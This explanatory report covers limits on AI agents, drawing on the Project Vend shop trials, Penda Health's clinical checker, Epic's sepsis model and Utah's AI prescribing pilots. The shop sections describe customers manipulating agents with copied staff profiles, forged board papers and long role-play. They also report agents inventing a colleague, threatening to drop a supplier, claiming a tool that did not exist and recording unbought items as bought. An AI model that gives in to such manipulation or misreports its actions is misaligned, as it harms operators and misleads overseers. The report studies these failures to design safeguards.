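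## Retail purchasing: what a trial shop run by an AI agent revealed

The agents in the Beer Game choose only how much to order. An agent that runs a shop also sets prices and deals with customers, some of whom will try to talk it into a bad deal. In spring 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The shop lost money, partly because the agent sold goods for less than it had paid.

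### The shop and its first limits

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's June 2025 report, *Project Vend*, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was called Claudius. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to staff on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also had an email tool for ordering stock and asking for help, but every message went to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

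The agent's prompt contained an instruction to make a profit and a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It also contained a request not to order far more than about 30 of each product, because that was all there was room for. Nothing outside the agent enforced these instructions. The published part of the prompt contains no minimum price or cap on discounts. The main protection was that a person at Andon Labs had to place every real order.

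### Failures a designer could have listed

After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy novelty, others wanted metal cubes too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and the shop's steepest loss came when it bought a large batch and priced them below cost.

The agent's discounting was just as predictable. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes, lower prices and free items, including a tungsten cube. It also gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. With that discount, the shop had to mark goods up by at least a third to break even. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

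The agent also told customers to pay through the payment app Venmo, using an account it had made up. Language models were already known to make up details, so a designer could have had software insert the account name instead.

Limits that block bad sales would not have prevented all of the agent's mistakes, because it also missed good sales. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

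### An episode nobody expected

On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called "Sarah". When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

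Anthropic does not know what caused this. The company notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since the agent's instructions described email when it was actually using Slack. A designer might have listed inventing a colleague as a risk, but probably would not have predicted this sequence of events. Limits on the consequences would still have helped. For example, the software could cap emails per hour, require approval for a change of supplier, and alert a person when the agent names a colleague who isn't on the staff list.

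### How customers persuaded the agents

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how customers tried to trick the agents, usually several times a day at each site.

Customers often got unprofitable deals just by asking. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent granted $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. In the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent estimated that filling the promotion's orders would have cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue. After a customer questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

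Other customers impersonated an Andon Labs employee by copying the employee's Slack profile, which worked because the agents saw only users' names. They persuaded an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person still had to make the final purchase. Andon Labs acknowledges that better foresight would have prevented the problem, but says that finding every security flaw before deployment is difficult.

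Late in 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test the agent. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks in which nearly 70 journalists could bargain with it. The first version, again on Sonnet 3.7, refused to order a PlayStation 5 while it had only a handful of users. Later, one reporter spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour giveaway. Another reporter accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away.

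The agent started with $1,000 and ended with a balance more than $1,000 below zero, so its balance was not a hard limit. The newspaper returned the PlayStation and reported a loss of hundreds of dollars in its headline. Human approval did not prevent the purchases because the approver was the reporter running the experiment, who had little reason to refuse. Andon Labs' staff had their own money to protect when they considered the MacBooks.

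Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), a report on the trial's second phase, suggests that the models give in because their training rewards helpfulness. In the newsroom's case, Anthropic and Andon Labs also blamed a full context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. As the conversation grew, the model lost track of its goals and rules. A test of ten messages might therefore miss a weakness that appears after a hundred. Repeated attempts can also succeed by chance alone. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 140 would succeed about three-quarters of the time.

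### What changed in the second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic moved the office shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent could now see what each item in stock had cost, track customers and orders in a database, and compare suppliers in a web browser. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering, but it still could not pay for anything itself.

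Anthropic also told the agent to check its costs and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its prices and quoted delivery times went up, but both became more realistic. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes. Adding a separate agent for T-shirts and other merchandise also worked well, probably because it gave each agent a clear job.

A supervising agent called Seymour Cash helped less. It set sales targets and said that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

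Suppose a shop gave away $100 a week in discounts, $50 in refunds and $50 in store credit. If these amounts changed in the same proportions as Anthropic's counts, the total would rise from $200 to $270. A limit on discounts alone would appear to work while the shop lost more money, so the limit should cover everything the agent gives away.

The two agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree on 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported thefts, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted invented votes in a poll to name the supervising agent, Seymour, and declared an employee the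 actual chief executive. People had to restore Seymour to the role.

An operator is unlikely to think of banning onion contracts in advance. But a list of permitted actions that allowed only buying stock for delivery within 30 days would have blocked both the contract and the job offer.

The journalists tested these changes too. Their second version used Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour in charge, and could place orders of up to $80 without approval. For a while it refused discounts. Then a reporter produced forged board papers suspending Seymour's powers. Claudius judged that they were probably fraudulent, and Seymour at first demanded confirmation, but after further discussion Seymour accepted them and everything became free again. The $80 limit did not prevent the giveaway because it applied only to the agent's purchases.

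### Better models or tighter limits

Weeks with a loss had become rare in the office shops by the end of the second phase. It is unclear from the records how much of this came from better models, because Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and prompts, and its staff grew tired of pushing for deals.

A newer model was not enough by itself, since Sonnet 4 offered the $1 Cybertruck. The effect of a hard limit is easier to isolate, because a log can record both what an agent decided to do and that the limit stopped it. The MacBook sale is one example. In another, a customer pretending to have $1 million persuaded an agent to write to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms, and a human reviewer stopped the email. Measuring the benefit of a better model requires comparing it with the old one. Anthropic could have run both models on the same recorded requests,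 each with and without the new limits, although recorded customers can't change tactics in response to the agent.

Resistance to forged documents may have improved since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test in which about 25 *Fortune* staff asked a newer Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. It rejected a fake letter on hotel notepaper, though a single letter is a much weaker test than 140 messages. When dozens of requests then arrived at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. The agent's trouble with simultaneous requests suggests a limit on how many it should have open at once.

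### Larger shops and newer models

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. SFist (2026) reports that the shop had a three-year lease and that Luna was given a company credit card and required to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. Luna failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day. It chooses the stock, prices, suppliers and staff, while employees serve customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

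In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) explains that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. This limit on Luna's authority gave the employee some protection against the agent's poor memory. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local news site's report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

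Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm and gave a Google Gemini agent a budget of $21,000 to run it. In the first month or so, the agent spent over $16,000 and the café took $5,700 in sales, though Andon Labs hoped that set-up costs explained much of the gap. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that it also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove.

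An Andon Labs employee blamed the context window, because the agent had no record of earlier orders once they dropped out of it. The budget allowed all these purchases, so a limit on days of supply would have been more useful. If the café used 40 gloves a day, for example, a 30-day limit would allow 1,200. The purchasing system would have to keep that count, since the agent can't be relied on to remember it.

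In late 2026, Andon Labs gave three leading models $1,000 for each of five online businesses and let them run for 77 hours without human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes a few written rules, including easy refunds and no unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money. These totals and averages come from the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

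| Model | Sales | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

Astra ranked first by profit without selling anything, because it spent the least. Over such a short period, this ranking favors agents that do very little.

### A written limit for each failure

Project Vend suggests a method other organisations can copy. They can give an agent a real job with little money at risk, log everything it does, invite people with a reason to pressure it, and write a limit for each failure. The limits below are examples with invented figures.

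| Failure | Limit | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales below cost | The till refuses any price less than 10% above cost | An incorrect cost record |
| Discounts, refunds, credit and free items | $50 a week in total, then a person approves | Many small gifts under the cap |
| Invented payment account | Software inserts the account details | Fraudulent changes to the stored details |
| Copied staff profile | Only verified account numbers can give instructions | A stolen account |
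| Too many requests | 20 open requests, with the rest in a queue | An urgent request at the back |

The log should record what the agent did as well as what it wrote. One GPT-5 agent gave the name and settings of a tool it claimed to use to fill Amazon shopping carts, but no such tool existed. Comparing its messages with its tool calls would expose this. Andon Labs has other models read short, overlapping stretches of conversation as they happen. These monitors often lack the context to tell whether a statement is true, so a reasoning model reads much longer stretches afterwards.

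New limits also need testing. At one site only people could issue refunds, and Andon Labs' staff once failed to respond for more than half an hour while customers waited. The supervising agent wrote many pages about a "nuclear payment crisis" and created many useless tasks. A fallback could tell customers when to expect an answer and then stop the agent from working on refunds until a person replies.

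### One operator and eager testers

All these shops depended on Andon Labs, which has since opened its platform to other users and so has a commercial interest in the results. The newsroom trial had independent reporters, but Andon Labs built the system and Anthropic supplied a model with fewer safeguards than its public version.

The customers were also unusual. Most worked for technology companies or newspapers and enjoyed breaking the agent, often in front of their colleagues. An ordinary shop would probably face fewer tricks, but a customer who found a way to get free goods might keep quiet about it. Andon Labs accepts this loss of realism in return for more testing. At Anthropic, customers tested the agent less as the novelty wore off, so a quiet month late in the trial is weak evidence that the agent had become safer.

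The published reports also don't compare the vending agent with a human shopkeeper who had the same fridge, budget and customers. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told *Fortune* in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better. A company with several offices could test this by randomly assigning a person to run some shops and an agent to run others, and paying testers to keep challenging both after the staff lose interest.

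## Clinics: tuning an AI checker's alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI system called AI Consult to check clinicians' decisions. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Unlike agents that prescribe, it only advises, so its limits concern when and how strongly it may interrupt the clinician. In a 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A later trial did not establish that patients did better.

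### Three levels of interruption

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a year's internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Whenever an officer finishes a key part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe three possible responses:

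| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

A red alert is a soft limit, like the warnings the Citigroup trader overrode. The clinician has to acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

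The first version of AI Consult, released in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*), but clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. That is a serious weakness in a safety check, because a clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask for help. The second version therefore checks every visit. This creates a risk of alert fatigue, in which people see so many unimportant warnings that they start to ignore important ones too.

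### The comparison of clinicians

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The analysis covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990 visits, add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about an AI system. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on four aspects of care, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

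| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. In the main period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

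Those figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and treatment errors in about 57%. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that such high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Random disagreement like this is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one.

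A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the records. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, typically about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note can earn a better score even if the patient receives the same care. This probably affected the scores for history-taking most. Longer notes are a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong medications, which the physicians also recorded. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

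### Patients and harm

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about the others. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In three cases it failed to prevent a mistake, including the prescription of a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. One infant in the AI group died after arriving with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The clinician may never have seen them, because the software did not display red alerts reliably in the first weeks.

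Before this study, Penda had audited 100 cases from the first version and found no unsafe advice. In a much larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians assessed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 (7.8%), with major concerns in 37 of these. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the potentially harmful advice in 67 cases, although follow-up found no resulting injury. In 118 visits, the advice helped reduce a risk in the clinician's original notes.

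If 7.8% of the advice was harmful, an audit of 100 random cases would have only about a 0.03% chance of finding no harmful advice. Chance therefore can't explain the gap, and Penda's auditors probably used a more lenient definition of harm. For major concerns alone, which affected 2.5% of visits, an audit of that size would have about an 8% chance of finding none. Clinicians' opinions were even less informative, because they gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated from the first version, as Obong'o and colleagues report.

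### From early rollout to active use

The difference between the first month and the main period came from changes to the alerts, the software and the clinicians' working habits. Some of this work began before release. Penda first planned to check the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda ran the check whenever the clinician finished a field instead. Testers also found a loop in which acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check, which could raise another red alert.

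Penda set the alert thresholds by writing examples of red, yellow and green cases into the model's prompt. A record without vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always had to be red. Gaps in the patient's history also produced red alerts at first. These alerts were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to take notes very differently, so Penda relaxed the threshold. After release, clinicians' feedback led to further changes, such as removing requests for tests that the clinics can't perform.

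Penda's staff also watched clinicians at work and found that the tool was often slow. When many clinicians used it at once, responses took much longer than they had in testing, and advice arrived after the clinician had made a decision. A load test with every clinic connected would probably have revealed this before release. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Advice also came too late for some clinicians because they wrote up their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

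To see whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was still red. At the start this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little. Penda's reviewers judged most of the red alerts to be sound. They therefore concentrated on the clinicians' response, with three measures:

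- respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others every week;
- teaching sessions used real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care;
- each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and their ranking among colleagues.

The share left in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The share of visits with a red alert at the first check also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. The coaching did not reach everyone, and among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate rose again towards the end.

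Penda made these changes at nearly the same time, so the study can't show how much each contributed. A clinician with a poor ranking could also improve it by rewording notes until the alerts cleared, without treating patients any differently. Penda could check for this by having a physician review a sample of cleared alerts. The target should not be zero, because some alerts may be unwarranted. One clinician complained that the tool showed red for an injection even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down.

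The alerts also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, that difference adds up to more than an hour.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial designed to measure patients' outcomes, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. NIHR Birmingham BRC announced the results on 26 June 2026 in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

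The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers had planned for enough patients to detect a halving of failures, but a checklist-like tool was more likely to have a smaller effect.

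A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in 28% of cases.

These figures support getting clinicians to pay more attention to red alerts, but not requiring them to comply. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day. If 35% of visits produce a red alert and 4% of those alerts contain poor advice, clinicians required to comply would have to follow poor advice for about 14 patients a day.

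The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, so it tested the tool in routine use and can't show what intensive coaching might achieve. It also began four days after the earlier study at the same company ended, so some clinicians in the group without AI Consult may already have learned from its alerts. That would make the tool look less useful than it was.

Rare benefits are also hard to detect. A Nairobi clinician told NPR (carried by Michigan Public, 2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart defect without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues' trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. But the model cost only $0.04 per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics. It is reasonable for Penda to keep such a cheap tool, provided Penda does not count on it to reduce treatment failures.

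### Choosing an alert threshold

As a made-up example, suppose 20 of a clinic's 1,000 visits contain a serious error, and the clinic can choose between two thresholds for showing a pop-up.

| | Strict threshold | Sensitive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors caught | 12 | 18 |
| Serious errors missed | 8 | 2 |
| False alerts | 20 | 150 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 38% | 11% |

The sensitive threshold catches six more errors but also raises 130 more false alerts, or about 22 for each extra error. That might be worthwhile if clinicians investigated every alert. But suppose they act on 80% of correct alerts under the strict threshold and only 50% under the sensitive one, because most of its alerts are false. Clinicians would then correct an average of 9.6 errors under the strict threshold (80% of 12) and 9 under the sensitive one (50% of 18). The sensitive threshold is better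 only if clinicians act on more than 53% of its correct alerts.

A clinic can partly avoid this choice by using both thresholds. Cases above the strict one produce a red pop-up, and cases between the two produce a yellow bell. If clinicians act on a third of the six errors flagged by yellow bells, the total rises to 11.6, with only 32 pop-ups. Penda's first design had only red pop-ups, and Penda added yellow bells after testing for much the same reason.

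Penda's red alerts were far more common than in this example, appearing in 45% of visits at the start. The panel's 92% rating suggests that most of them gave sensible advice, but that doesn't always justify an interruption. A clinician who sees pop-ups in nine of every 20 visits can't easily tell which ones are urgent, such as an alert about a child who needs oxygen.

Korom and colleagues also compared the final colour of each visit with the physicians' ratings, which shows where the thresholds worked:

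| Final colour | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in choosing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 34% | 31% |

The colours identified the riskier visits when the checker assessed treatment, but not when it assessed tests. Even for treatment, a green tick did not guarantee good care. On this evidence, Penda could downgrade most alerts about tests to yellow until it had improved them, so that clinicians could give more attention to alerts about treatment.

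### What silent running can measure

A clinic needs data on its own patients to choose a threshold. It can collect the data by running the checker in shadow mode, which medical researchers often call a silent trial. Clinicians do not see the output, so patients are not exposed to untested advice.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney has a blockage. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, before the hospital went live with it. The researchers traced the failure to differences in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images. After they corrected these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

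Silent running can also measure how quickly a system responds, how often data are missing and how often patients fall outside the group the system was designed for, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team in England used silent running to choose the settings for software that reads chest X-rays. There is still no formal guidance on how to run such trials, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that their methods vary widely.

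Shadow mode can't show how clinicians respond to alerts, because they never see any. Penda ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians without access, and about 40% of their visits would have ended in red. In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many visits in red. Shadow mode alone would not have revealed this, even with a review confirming that the alerts were sound. It would also have missed the longer visits, the learning over time and any harmful advice that clinicians adopted.

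Silent alerts also raise an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician in the group without access. AI Consult had logged several red alerts recommending closer examination of the patient's heart and lungs. At the time, nobody knew whether the tool was reliable enough to justify interrupting clinicians. Even so, a clinic could decide in advance that a senior clinician will see silent alerts about a short list of life-threatening conditions. This would slightly weaken the comparison between the groups, but it would let the clinic act on a warning that might save a patient.

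### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted an alert system without first checking its accuracy on their own patients. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the system in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses a conventional statistical model to score each patient's risk from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

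In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The following year, Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model scored 0.63 on the same scale from chance to perfect, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

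The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called these imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may be accurate but too late to help.

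Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

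| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Overall accuracy (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

The new version was more accurate than the old one in all four systems, and this time the results were consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But no single threshold would suit every system. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

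Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. The false alarm rate also depends on the method of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, or about six false alarms for each real case. Counting every prediction separately gave about 24. A hospital that plans its staffing around the lower figure could greatly underestimate the interruptions.

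Epic also advises against relying on the second version's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, and at Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Hospitals still need another way to detect sepsis in them. The study did not test whether the alerts save lives.

In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 still used the first. An organisation that wants to switch could run the new version silently beside the old one for a few months and use its own results to choose a threshold. It could then measure how nurses and doctors respond to the alerts on a few wards before extending them to the rest.

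## Prescribing: Utah's staged removal of physician review

Penda's AI checker only advises clinicians, but two AI agents in Utah can prescribe. Doctronic's agent renews existing prescriptions. Nolla Health's agent, which began operating on 5 October 2026, issues new prescriptions for acne. In both pilots, a physician approves every prescription at first. Later, physicians review prescriptions only after the agent has issued them, and in the last stage they check a sample. There is not yet enough evidence to show that either agent is ready for the last stage.

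A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive particular rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene. Drug Topics (2026) reported in April that Utah has also made an agreement with a third company, Legion Health.

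| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Issue new prescriptions for acne |
| Permitted drugs | 192 listed drugs | A short list of topical treatments |
| Physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Final stage | Review of 5–10% of renewals each month | Review of a weekly sample |
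| Price | $4 a renewal | From $4.99 a month |

The account of Nolla's stages comes from Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The account of Doctronic's comes from Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Other accounts of Doctronic's stages differ. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, which also gives the $4 price, describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases.

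### What Doctronic's agent may do

The 192 drugs include common treatments for high blood pressure, depression, diabetes and asthma, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. The agent may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal has five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and the agent matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
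3. The agent searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
4. The agent asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates the case to a physician.

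Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians. After a limited number of renewals, which varies by drug, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

Software can enforce the drug list and the identity check whatever the agent decides, but many of the reasons for escalation depend on the conversation. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, the agent may have no reason to escalate.

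Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of requests its agent accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and a random selection of conversations. It must also report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of. Limiting the reports to known harm is a weakness, because a patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital that never contacts Doctronic. The company could find more of these cases by messaging every patient a few weeks after a renewal, much as Penda phones its patients after eight days.

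### Insurance and liability

The agreement doesn't require insurance, but Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic had bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI system. Yet the company's terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for harm from renewals.

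The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which runs for 12 months from launch, bars Nolla's terms from excluding or limiting the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the agent's outputs. Nolla also had to submit those terms for review before launch. Liability gives the company a financial reason to set the agent's limits carefully, though it doesn't stop the agent from making mistakes.

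### Evidence from before the launch

Doctronic supported its application with a study, co-authored by both its founders, that compared its AI with physicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. At least 95% of the cases with different diagnoses must therefore have counted as having matching treatment. That can be reasonable, since many minor illnesses are treated the same way, but it makes 99.2% easier to reach.

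The study also covered urgent care, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. An urgent-care physician needs to find out what is wrong today, while a physician renewing a blood-pressure drug needs to know what has changed since the last visit. That information may be in a laboratory result the patient has never seen.

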